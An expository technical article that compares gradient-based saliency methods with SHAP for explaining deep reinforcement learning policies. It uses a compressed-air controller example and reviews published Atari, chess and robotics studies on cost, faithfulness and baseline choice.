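# Gradient saliency and SHAP for explaining deep reinforcement learning policies: cost and explanation quality

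## What it means to explain a policy by its inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. Over many steps, training shifts the agent towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network chooses the actions, and an engineer cannot read its thousands of learned weights like a written control rule.

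One common way to explain a policy is to score how much each part of the observation mattered to a given action, without changing the network. Gradient saliency computes these scores from derivatives, usually with very little computation. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values from cooperative game theory, divides credit for the action among the inputs, and can need thousands of runs of the network to explain a single action. Whether gradient saliency can replace SHAP depends first on what each measures.

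### A controller with three sensors

Take a compressed-air station in a factory. Suppose its controller reads the line pressure, the demand for air and the oil temperature, and every few seconds sets the speed of the compressor's motor as a percentage of the maximum. The three readings make up the observation, each reading is a feature, and the speed is the action. The reward might subtract a little for electricity and a lot for pressure too low to run the factory's machines. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

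G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The policy is the function that maps the observation to the action. This one outputs a single speed; a policy for a video game more often outputs a probability for each of a handful of joystick moves. (Strictly, the state is the full condition of the surroundings and the observation is whatever part of it the agent receives, but much of the literature writes "state" for both.)

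Agents often learn value functions as well. The state value V is the return the agent can expect from the present state if it follows its policy. The action value Q is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action first and then follows its policy. The training method determines which of these a network outputs. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a deep Q-network (DQN) as outputting a Q-value for every action at once, with the agent taking the action that has the highest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy directly.

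An attribution scores how much each feature mattered to one output, and the scores can change depending on which output is chosen. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) imagine a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but the road to the left is equally long. The sign's direction therefore strongly affects the turn but has no effect on the distance driven. The sign also shows the distance to the destination, which the car ignores but an observer could use to predict the car's return. Beechey et al. therefore separate an agent's behaviour, such as an action probability or a motor speed, from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes, such as a learned Q-value. They argue that earlier work with Shapley values often conflated the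 three.

### Two questions about one decision

Suppose training has left the compressor's network behaving like a simple rule. With pressure in bar and demand in cubic metres per minute,

speed = 50 + 40 × (7 − pressure) + 5 × (demand − 10),

cut off at 0 and 100 per cent. The rule ignores oil temperature. In typical conditions, with 7 bar and a demand of 10, the motor runs at 50 per cent. Now the pressure slips to 6.5 bar, demand rises to 12, and the controller asks for 80 per cent.

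Gradient saliency measures how the action would change if one reading moved slightly. SHAP measures how much each reading contributes to the difference between this action and a typical one. The table gives both measures for this moment and for a worse one, when the pressure has dropped to 5 bar and the motor is already at full speed.

| Reading | Slope at 6.5 bar | Share of the +30 points | Slope at 5 bar | Share of the +50 points |
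|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | −40 per bar | +20 | 0 | +45 |
| Demand | +5 per m³/min | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Oil temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 6.5 bar the pressure has a negative slope and a positive share, and both are correct. The share is positive because low pressure has raised the speed, and the slope is negative because more pressure would lower it. An operator who wants to slow the motor needs the slope, and treating the share as an instruction would mislead them. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) makes the same point with the function x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1). Relative to a baseline of zero, each input contributes +1 to the output, but increasing both inputs by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

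The shares of 45 and 5 are averages over the two orders in which the readings can be revealed. At 5 bar the slopes are zero. The motor is already at full speed, so slightly lower pressure changes nothing, even though pressure is the main reason it runs that fast. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a one-variable version of this case, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, to argue against using gradients as attributions. The objection holds if one wants to know why the speed is 100 and not 50. But zero is the correct answer if one wants to know what the controller will do when the pressure drops a little further.

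The two kinds of score also have different units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience study, notes that a slope has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has units of output. It calls slopes "sensitivity" and reserves "attribution" for contributions, although the wider usage of "attribution" covers both. Its example is sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but the whole output comes from the cosine term, so slopes identify x₁ as the important feature and contributions identify x₂.

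Units matter because people compare scores across features. Recording the compressor's pressure in millibars rather than bar shrinks its slope from 40 to 0.04, well below the 5 for demand, although the controller behaves the same way. The shares of 20 and 10 do not change. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which applied both methods to a real compressed-air controller, recommends gradient saliency for ranking features and finding the direction of their effects, but not for explaining individual decisions in detail. The advice on individual decisions seems about right, but the quality of the ranking depends on how well the inputs are scaled.

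### From one decision to many

Scores for one moment make up a local explanation. To describe the policy as a whole, a global explanation, one usually computes scores at many states and averages them. (The words carry a second meaning: *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses "local" for the effect of tiny changes and "global" for effects measured against a baseline, even when both concern a single input.)

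Averaging the shares over many states can also hide a feature's influence. If the pressure spends half the day below 7 bar and half above, its shares will be positive in one half and negative in the other and may average to zero, so many summaries average absolute values instead. The average also depends on which states are included. A good controller keeps the pressure near 7 bar, so the states it visits will include very few at 5 bar, and those few may be the ones an inspector cares about. Perhaps for this reason, the compressed-air study reports SHAP importance over the whole dataset, scatter plots for single features, and breakdowns of selected corner cases.

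### Forward and backward passes

The network computes an action by sending the observation through its layers in turn. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. One run from observation to output is called a forward pass.

A backward pass starts from one output number and works back through the same layers, using the chain rule and intermediate values stored during the forward pass to compute the derivative of that output with respect to every feature. The amount of arithmetic is of the same order as in a forward pass, and one backward pass is enough whether the observation contains three sensor readings or the 28,224 numbers in a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel game frames. Each additional output needs its own backward pass, so a controller with five setpoints needs five, unless someone first adds the setpoints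 into one number.

SHAP requires the network's output when some features are known and the rest are not, for many different choices of known features. Three sensors allow 8 such subsets, and sixteen features allow 65,536. A stack of frames allows too many to evaluate, so practical methods sample subsets or use shortcuts. Each subset evaluated takes at least one forward pass, and usually many, because the unknown readings have to take a range of plausible values.

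### Faithful and plausible explanations

A score that is quick to compute is of little use if it is wrong, and errors are hard to see in a picture that looks sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses the standard terms plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination when someone will act on it.

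In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained deep agents that scored well at Pong, a video game in which two paddles return a ball. Importance maps for these agents highlighted the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which a human player would also watch. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play, the agents fell to the level of random play. The game's code makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights correlate at above 99 per cent, and an agent can do well by copying the opponent. The researchers' clue was another agent's policy, a readable decision tree that compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

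The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but they marked everything else that moved too, and viewers who knew Pong supplied the rest of the explanation. The agents had never encountered a screen without an opponent, so their performance may have collapsed partly because the image was unfamiliar, and not only because information was missing. Even so, the maps did not indicate that the agents would fail without the opponent, which was what viewers most needed to know.

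Researchers often infer more from a saliency map than it shows. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about deep reinforcement learning agents, in 11 papers, that rested on saliency maps. Forty of them proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey's team cast doubt on a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The claim is that the agent aims for a tunnel through the bricks, because the saliency map highlights that area. When the team mirrored the wall, the highlighted region did not move with the tunnel.

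Faithfulness cannot be measured directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers studying language models have to rely on proxies, which are based on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. According to Cheng and colleagues, the usual proxy in deep reinforcement learning is to remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops.

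### Pixels for one method, sensor readings for the other

The published record ought to show which method does better, but researchers have mostly used the two on different kinds of agent. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers, with a cut-off at 2024. The survey lists 54 works that explain an action by the importance of features. Of these, 32 use saliency maps and 13 use SHAP. (The lists of works for SHAP and for LIME, a related method, add up to 16 against a printed subtotal of 15, which is too small a discrepancy to matter.)

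Most of the saliency experiments used Atari games. The SHAP studies cover applications such as traffic lights, cranes, emergency control of power grids and a robot that moves a lever, where the observation is usually a short list of named quantities. This split is partly a matter of definition, because the survey describes saliency maps as a tool for agents whose state is an image. But a few of the saliency studies score non-visual features, and one study combines SHAP with activation maps for an agent that receives both an image and a vector.

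Of the 32 saliency works in these counts, only seven are classed as gradient methods; fifteen take their maps from attention modules in the network and ten perturb the image. Four of the seven use Grad-CAM, which weights the outputs of a convolutional layer by gradients but does not trace the gradients back to individual pixels. One uses integrated gradients, one uses no gradients at all according to the survey itself, and only one takes the plain derivative of the output with respect to the input image. Yet 21 of the 46 claims tallied by Atrey and colleagues rested on plain derivatives, so researchers seem to use them to illustrate an agent more often than they study them.

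These differences make results from separate studies hard to compare. If saliency maps mislead viewers of Breakout and SHAP gives engineers a sensible account of a crane, the difference may come from the method, the size of the network, or the number of features. Some features are also easier to interpret than others. An engineer knows how line pressure should affect a motor and can notice a score with the wrong sign, but has no such expectation for one pixel among 28,224. Some researchers address this by condensing the image first. *ReShap* (2026) passes each stack of Atari frames through a network that reduces it to 16 features, which SHAP then scores. This makes SHAP feasible to compute, but somebody still has to work out what each feature represents.

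Comparisons within one study would be more conclusive, but they are scarce. Saulières counts 55 works out of 238 that compare their explanations with those of another method. Even within one study, the way results are processed can make them hard to compare. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several saliency methods after taking absolute values and normalising them, which removes the sign that a SHAP value carries. The compressed-air study ran gradients and SHAP on the same controller, but its SHAP values explain the sum of all the controller's outputs. An input that turned one compressor up and another down by the same amount would have a SHAP value of zero, even though the gradient for either compressor alone could be large.

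## How gradient saliency is computed

Gradient saliency came to reinforcement learning from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to find the pixels that most affected an image classifier's score for a given class. Applied to a policy, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the observation and store the intermediate values.
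2. Choose one number y from the output, such as the score of the action the agent took.
3. Backpropagate from y to the input, which gives the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ for every feature xᵢ.
4. Keep the signs of the derivatives, or take absolute values.
5. Display the scores over the observation, or average them over many observations.

The derivatives are the weights of a linear approximation to the output around the current observation. If each feature xᵢ changes by a small amount dᵢ, the output y changes by about Σᵢ dᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ. Simonyan and colleagues describe the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most.

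The gradient's sign is usually worth keeping for a sensor reading, but for a pixel it often depends on contrast. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball classifier whose derivative is positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one. They got clearer maps on photographs by taking absolute values. They also cap the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

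Showing saliency maps as video also requires choosing a colour scale. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that maps of a game flashed when they rescaled each frame separately, and changed more smoothly when they used one scale for the whole video. Rescaling each frame can also mislead, because it spreads the derivatives across the full colour range even when they are all close to zero.

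### Which output to differentiate

A policy for a video game usually computes one score per action, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Either a logit or a probability can serve as y. With two actions, the derivative of one action's probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the difference between its logit and the other action's. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so using p as y produces a nearly blank map when the agent is confident.

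Differentiating a single logit avoids the blank map but creates another problem. If a feature adds 5 to every logit, each logit can have a large derivative with respect to that feature, even though the action probabilities don't change. Differentiating the chosen action's logit minus its closest rival's avoids both problems, and the result can be used to explain why the policy prefers the chosen action to that rival.

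Q-values have the same problem as single logits. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that each output of a value-based agent combines how good the current state is with how good one action is in that state. This can be written Q = V + A, where V is the value of the state and the advantage A is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average. The gradient of Q is therefore the gradient of V, which is the same for every action, plus the gradient of A. In a game with several lives, the display of remaining lives may affect the return from every action about equally, so it could dominate the map for each Q-value without affecting which action the agent takes.

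Some networks compute V and A in separate streams before adding them, so one can differentiate either. When Rosynski and colleagues did this for a Breakout agent, the value stream had stronger gradients where the ball could break through the wall and score many points. The advantage stream focused slightly more on the agent's own paddle. The definitions of V and A would suggest this pattern, but the result comes from one agent and the difference was small. Agents trained with PPO usually also have a separate output for V, whose gradient explains the predicted return, not the choice of action.

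The simulated arm in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has 26 continuous outputs, one per muscle, so a full explanation of one movement has 26 sets of scores. Each output passes through tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. Differentiating after the tanh gives scores near zero for any muscle whose output is close to −1 or 1. The scores are larger when the gradient is taken before the tanh, but they then describe an internal signal rather than the command sent to the muscle.

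### Stacked frames and units

One frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so Atari agents often receive the last four frames together, and every pixel then has four scores. If a network estimates the ball's speed by subtracting its previous position from its latest one, the derivatives for the two frames have opposite signs, and adding the frames into one map would cancel them. Rosynski and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Breakout. In the earlier frames, the scores were positive where the ball had been and negative around its latest position. They therefore displayed only the latest frame for most gradient maps, which left out whatever the agent used from the earlier frames.

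Unlike pixels, sensor readings do not share a common scale, so practitioners usually standardise each reading before it enters the network, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The derivative with respect to the standardised reading is σ times the slope in the original units. Suppose the compressor's pressure has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar and its demand has one of 3 m³/min. The slopes of −40 and 5 become −4 and 15, and demand now ranks above pressure. Both rankings are correct, but the original slopes compare a change of one bar with a change of one cubic metre per minute, while the new ones compare typical changes in each reading. Anyone reporting on such a controller should state which slopes they used and which data supplied σ, because a controller that holds the pressure steady reduces its σ and so makes pressure look less important.

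### Repairs for flat and noisy gradients

Standardising does not help when the output has saturated. If the compressor's motor is already at full speed, for example, every slope is zero. The gradients can also be noisy. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the derivative jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph too slightly for a person to see. The classifier still gave the right answer, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even compared with the largest derivative in the image. They think such fluctuations probably cause speckled maps, but acknowledge that a network might really depend on scattered pixels.

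Researchers have proposed many variants. In the table, x′ is a baseline input, Aₖ is one of the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer outputs, and Rⱼ is the relevance already assigned to unit j in the layer above.

| Method | Score | Passes for one output | Intended repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂y/∂xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward | none |
| Input × Gradient | xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ | 1 forward, 1 backward | turn a slope into a contribution |
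| SmoothGrad | mean of ∂y/∂xᵢ over n noisy copies of x | n forward, n backward | noise |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mean of ∂y/∂xᵢ on the line from x′ to x | m forward, m backward, for m points on the line | saturation |
| Guided backpropagation | ∂y/∂xᵢ, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | 1 forward, 1 backward | clutter from features that lower the output |
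| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where αₖ is the mean of ∂y/∂Aₖ over the grid | 1 forward, 1 backward as far as the chosen layer | pixel noise, and maps that do not depend on the chosen output |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ qᵢ′ⱼ) Rⱼ, layer by layer | 1 forward, 1 backward | saturation, and scores that do not add up to the output |

Input × Gradient depends on where the input's scale has its zero. At 6.5 bar, the compressor's pressure scores −40 × 6.5 = −260. If the sensor reported absolute pressure, which is about 1 bar higher, the score would be −300 for the same controller in the same state. If it reported the deviation from the usual 7 bar, the score would be +20, the same as the pressure's share in the earlier table. Plain gradients do not change when the zero moves. In images, zero is usually black, and Smilkov and colleagues note that black pixels then never appear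 on the map, even if the task is to find a black ball. They add that the product often looks sharper than the gradient, but the sharpness may come from edges in the image itself. Multiplying by the input also does not help with saturation, because when the gradient is zero, the product is zero too.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the observation, each with random noise added. For photographs, noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. However, the copies can contain impossible values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6 per cent of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to samples outside the valid range. Games like Breakout have large black areas, where about half of the noisy values would fall below zero. Adding noise to sensor data could produce readings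 that the agent never met in training.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the actual observation. A feature that has saturated the output still gets credit, because the average includes the part of the line where the output was changing. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the observation and the baseline, y(x) − y(x′), a property called completeness. For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black baseline and notes that most networks have some baseline where the prediction is near zero. A controller often has no such neutral input. For example, zero pressure in the compressed-air line would be an emergency, so the typical operating point is a more sensible baseline. The choice of baseline changes the scores. GradientSHAP, a form of SHAP, averages over many baselines instead of one. DeepLIFT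 also uses a baseline but avoids computing the gradient at many points. According to *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023), it approximates the average gradient from the difference in each unit's activation between the two ends of the line.

In ordinary backpropagation, a gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also requires the incoming gradient to be positive. Input scores can still be negative because first-layer weights may be negative. The result is no longer the derivative of the network's output, so it cannot be used to predict how the action would respond to a small change in the input. Grad-CAM keeps true derivatives but stops at a convolutional layer and averages them over the grid, producing a coarse map that is then enlarged to the size of the frame. Grad-CAM does not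 work for a plain list of sensor readings.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the output and divides it among the units below in proportion to their contributions qᵢⱼ. In the basic version, qᵢⱼ is the activation of the lower unit times the connecting weight. For ReLU networks this gives the same scores as Input × Gradient, as *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* notes, so it does not solve the saturation problem in those networks. Researchers therefore use modified rules, such as keeping only the positive contributions. The scores then depend on how the network is built, so two networks that give identical outputs for every input can get different LRP scores. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this is also true of DeepLIFT, but not of SmoothGrad or SHAP.

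### Early results on Atari agents

Rosynski and colleagues applied plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and combinations of these to agents for Breakout and Seaquest. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots at fish, picks up divers and has to surface for oxygen. Plain gradients mixed the important objects with so much noise that the team considered them very poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation marked most of the relevant objects consistently from frame to frame. Grad-CAM missed the oxygen bar and the collected divers, and its maps were often inverted, with dark objects on a bright background.

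Grad-CAM is supposed to produce a different map for each action. The team expected it to highlight the fish that the submarine was about to avoid or attack, but found no visible link between the map and the action. The maps seemed to show what the network could detect, which is only part of explaining a decision.

Their best results came from debugging. One Seaquest agent achieved a good score of 3,000 to 3,500 points, but guided backpropagation produced strong, chaotic gradients in its value stream. The team traced these to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams, neither of which was apparent from the score. A modified Grad-CAM produced readable maps for another agent after 325 episodes of training, while learning was not visible in the rewards until about episode 1,500. The same variant produced nothing useful once that agent was well trained.

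The team judged all these maps by eye. They also rejected an earlier finding from image classification, that guided backpropagation behaves like an edge detector, without repeating the test behind it. That test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. Their results are better evidence that gradient maps can reveal a broken network than that a clean-looking map is faithful.

### Checking one method against others

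*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures saliency maps instead of judging them by eye. It adds up the scores of all pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball or the paddle, averages these totals over 50 fixed observations, and tracks the averages through training. Its main method is LRP, chosen because LRP maps are sharper than gradient maps and need far fewer passes than altering the image piece by piece.

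To support the choice, they measured how much of each map fell on objects in a custom version of Pong. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation saliency all put more than 60 per cent on the background, while LRP put the largest share on the objects. This makes LRP convenient for studying objects but not more faithful, since a network could be sensitive to the background. The LRP rule for these games also keeps only positive contributions, which may account for some of the sharpness.

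By the end of training, LRP assigned the bricks in Breakout about 60 per cent of the relevance scores for agents trained with DQN or its relative QR-DQN, and about 20 per cent for agents trained with PPO or the related A2C. All three alternative methods also indicated that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks, although SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight for PPO and A2C than the others did. When the team changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and a wall, which the maps had marked as unimportant, made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

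Other results were less consistent across methods. In the custom Pong, all methods agreed on which of two balls an agent favoured, but gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation gave more weight to the agent's displayed score than LRP did. The researchers suspect that blurry maps spread the paddle's saliency onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen.

For the simulated arm, the study tested whether agents rely more on seeing the buttons they must press if the buttons move around. LRP indicated that they do (p = 0.009). Plain gradients also suggested this, but the test was inconclusive, with p above the study's threshold of 0.01. The two results may hardly differ, since 0.009 is only just below the threshold.

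The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because LRP, gradients and SmoothGrad all work backwards through the same network. All the maps explain the last hidden layer, which in PPO and A2C agents feeds both the action and the value estimate. A high score on the bricks could therefore reflect the expected return as much as the next move, so the recolouring experiment was needed to show that the bricks affected play.

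### Altering the observation instead

Perturbation saliency changes part of the observation, runs the network again and records how far the output moves, without computing a gradient. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adopted it because they found maps from plain gradients hard to interpret. A gradient reflects every possible small change to the pixels, including many that would never occur in the game. Blurring the area around the ball has a clearer meaning, because it makes the agent less certain where the ball is.

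For each frame, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on the original frame and record the logits.
2. Blur a small round area centred on one pixel, with the blur fading out towards the edges.
3. Run the network on the altered frame and compute half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. This is the score for that location.
4. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction, and enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the frame.

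The frames measure 80 by 80 pixels, so the grid has 16 × 16 = 256 locations, and one map takes 257 forward passes. Scoring every pixel would take 6,401. The same passes also give a map for the state value, computed from the squared change in V, and the two maps generally highlighted very different regions. Squaring removes the sign of each change, and summing over all the logits means the map is not specific to any one action. The method also cannot show whether an area of uniform colour matters, because blurring leaves it unchanged.

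To test the maps, Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with extra "hint" pixels that revealed an expert's move, and others on frames where these pixels were random. Both kinds of agent played similarly, but the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for agents trained with useful hints. When 31 students judged which of two Breakout agents was more robust, the share who chose the one trained without useful hints rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent after they saw the maps. This is good evidence that the method can find a shortcut in a known place, but it does not show that viewers would recognise one they had not been led to look for.

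Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, address the missing link to a particular action. Their example is a chess position in which White wins material by moving a bishop. The white queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move worse, so methods based on V or on a single Q-value mark it as important. Their method, SARFA, removes one piece at a time and compares the Q-values before and after in three steps:

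1. Apply a softmax to the Q-values of all moves, and compute Δp, the drop in the share of the chosen move. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, Δp is zero, which deals with the queen.
2. Apply a softmax to the other moves alone, measure how much their shares have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, and set K = 1/(1 + D). K is close to 1 if the other moves keep their relative standing.
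3. Combine the two as 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is high only if both are high.

Because of the softmax, Δp again depends on the units of the Q-values. Measuring them in hundredths of a pawn instead of pawns would multiply them by 100 and change every Δp.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, with or without a map of the pieces that mattered to the correct move. Players solved 57 per cent without a map and 72 per cent with SARFA's maps. They solved only 41 per cent with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25 per cent with maps based on the change in one Q-value, so a poor explanation can evidently be worse than none. Puri and colleagues describe the Q-value method as marginally better than no map, but their own figures contradict this. The puzzles measure whether a map helps people find a good move, and SARFA's maps could do that without reflecting how the program found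 the move. The program, Stockfish, searches through possible moves and is not fully differentiable, so a gradient method could not have explained it.

Removing one piece at a time takes few runs, at most one per piece plus one for the original position, but it ignores combinations. If two sensors report the same pressure and the controller can manage with either, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Puri and colleagues list this as a limitation of SARFA and suggest altering several features together, as SHAP does.

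## How SHAP is computed for a policy

A method that alters several features together needs a rule for which combinations to try and how to divide the credit among the features. SHAP uses the rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants.

Beechey and colleagues explain the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a bill needs a majority. The parties declare their support one at a time, in random order. Whichever party declares second completes the majority, and the other two add nothing. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only 2 seats. For a policy, the features replace the parties and the network's output replaces the vote.

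### The formula and its axioms

Let F be the set of all n features. The characteristic function v(C) gives the output expected when only the features in a coalition C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The difference on the right is what feature i adds when it joins C. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

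Suppose the compressor is at 5 bar with a demand of 12, and unknown readings are replaced by typical values of 7 bar and a demand of 10. With both readings unknown, the speed is 50. Revealing only the demand raises it to 60, and revealing only the pressure raises it to 100, the cap. Pressure therefore adds 50 points if it is revealed before demand and 40 if it is revealed after, for an average of 45. Demand adds 10 if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, for an average of 5.

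Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- **Linearity:** if one output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
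- **Nullity:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and derived the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition. The uniqueness result holds only for a given characteristic function, and the axioms do not determine which function describes a policy with some of its inputs missing.

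Each feature can be in or out of a coalition, so n features give 2ⁿ coalitions to evaluate. For a simulated four-legged robot with 27 sensor readings, explaining a single moment requires evaluating about 134 million coalitions. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) point out in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that each coalition's value, v(C), is also an average over states, which multiplies the work again. A small version of Minesweeper, with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could compute exactly.

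### What an unknown feature means

A policy network needs a number for every input, so an unknown feature cannot be left blank. One could train a new policy for each coalition of features, but Beechey and colleagues object that the new policy would solve a different problem and might behave nothing like the original. A special placeholder value works only if the agent encountered it during training.

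They use two imaginary cars to show how much depends on this choice. At a junction, a sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and both cars turn right when they can read the whole sign. When the direction is hidden, car A turns at random, but car B still turns right if it can read the distance. For the probability of a right turn, the direction scores 0.5 and the distance 0 in car A's explanation, but each scores 0.25 in car B's. The two cars behave identically whenever the whole sign is visible, so watching them drive normally would not reveal which explanation is right.

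The usual solution is to average over values that the unknown features might have had. These come from background data, a set of N observations b¹ to bᴺ that someone recorded earlier:

v(C) = (1/N) Σₖ f(known features from x, all other features from bᵏ)

Here f is the output to explain and x is the current observation. The value v is the average output over the background data when no features are known, and f(x) when all features are known.

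Each coalition takes N forward passes. Filling in the missing features from the average observation is faster because it takes only one pass, but as Lundberg and Lee note, this assumes that the model is linear. Suppose the compressor's pressure is known to be 6 bar, and the background contains demands of 5 and 15. The corresponding speeds are 65 and 100, the second limited by the cap, and their average is 82.5. Using the average demand of 10 gives a speed of 90 instead.

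Drawing the missing values without regard to the known ones also assumes that the features are independent. If they are correlated, it can create impossible observations. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional average, taken only over observations that match the known features. But *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the SHAP software most researchers use implements only approximations that assume independence.

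The background data also determine what the current case is compared with. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, explained a network's estimate of the risk that a 67-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and sex accounted for most of the high estimate when he was compared with the general population, but no longer mattered when he was compared with other men over 60. Similarly, if the compressor's background data came only from busy mornings, when the pressure is typically 6.5 bar, a reading of 6.5 bar would score 0 instead of +20.

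The obvious source of background data for a reinforcement learning agent is its own experience. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues recorded ten episodes of each agent, which gave 10,000 observations for each simulated robot and about 1,700 for a lunar lander. They reduced each set either by random sampling or by grouping similar observations and keeping each group's average, which may be a state that the agent never visits.

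### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the outputs for many coalitions. For one observation it works as follows:

1. Sample K coalitions, and write each as a list z of ones and zeros, where zᵢ = 1 if feature i is known.
2. For each coalition, keep the known features of x and fill in the rest from the background data.
3. Run the policy on these composite observations, and average the outputs to get v(C).
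4. Give each coalition the weight w(C) = (n − 1) / (B · |C| · (n − |C|)), where B is the number of coalitions of the same size as C.
5. Fit the linear model g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ so as to minimise the weighted sum of squared errors. The coefficients φ₁ to φₙ are the estimated Shapley values.

The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so the fit has to match v(∅) and the actual output exactly, and the scores always add up to the difference between the two. Among the other coalitions, the weights are largest for the very small and very large ones. With 16 features, a coalition of 1 or 15 features has 3,432 times the weight of a coalition of 8.

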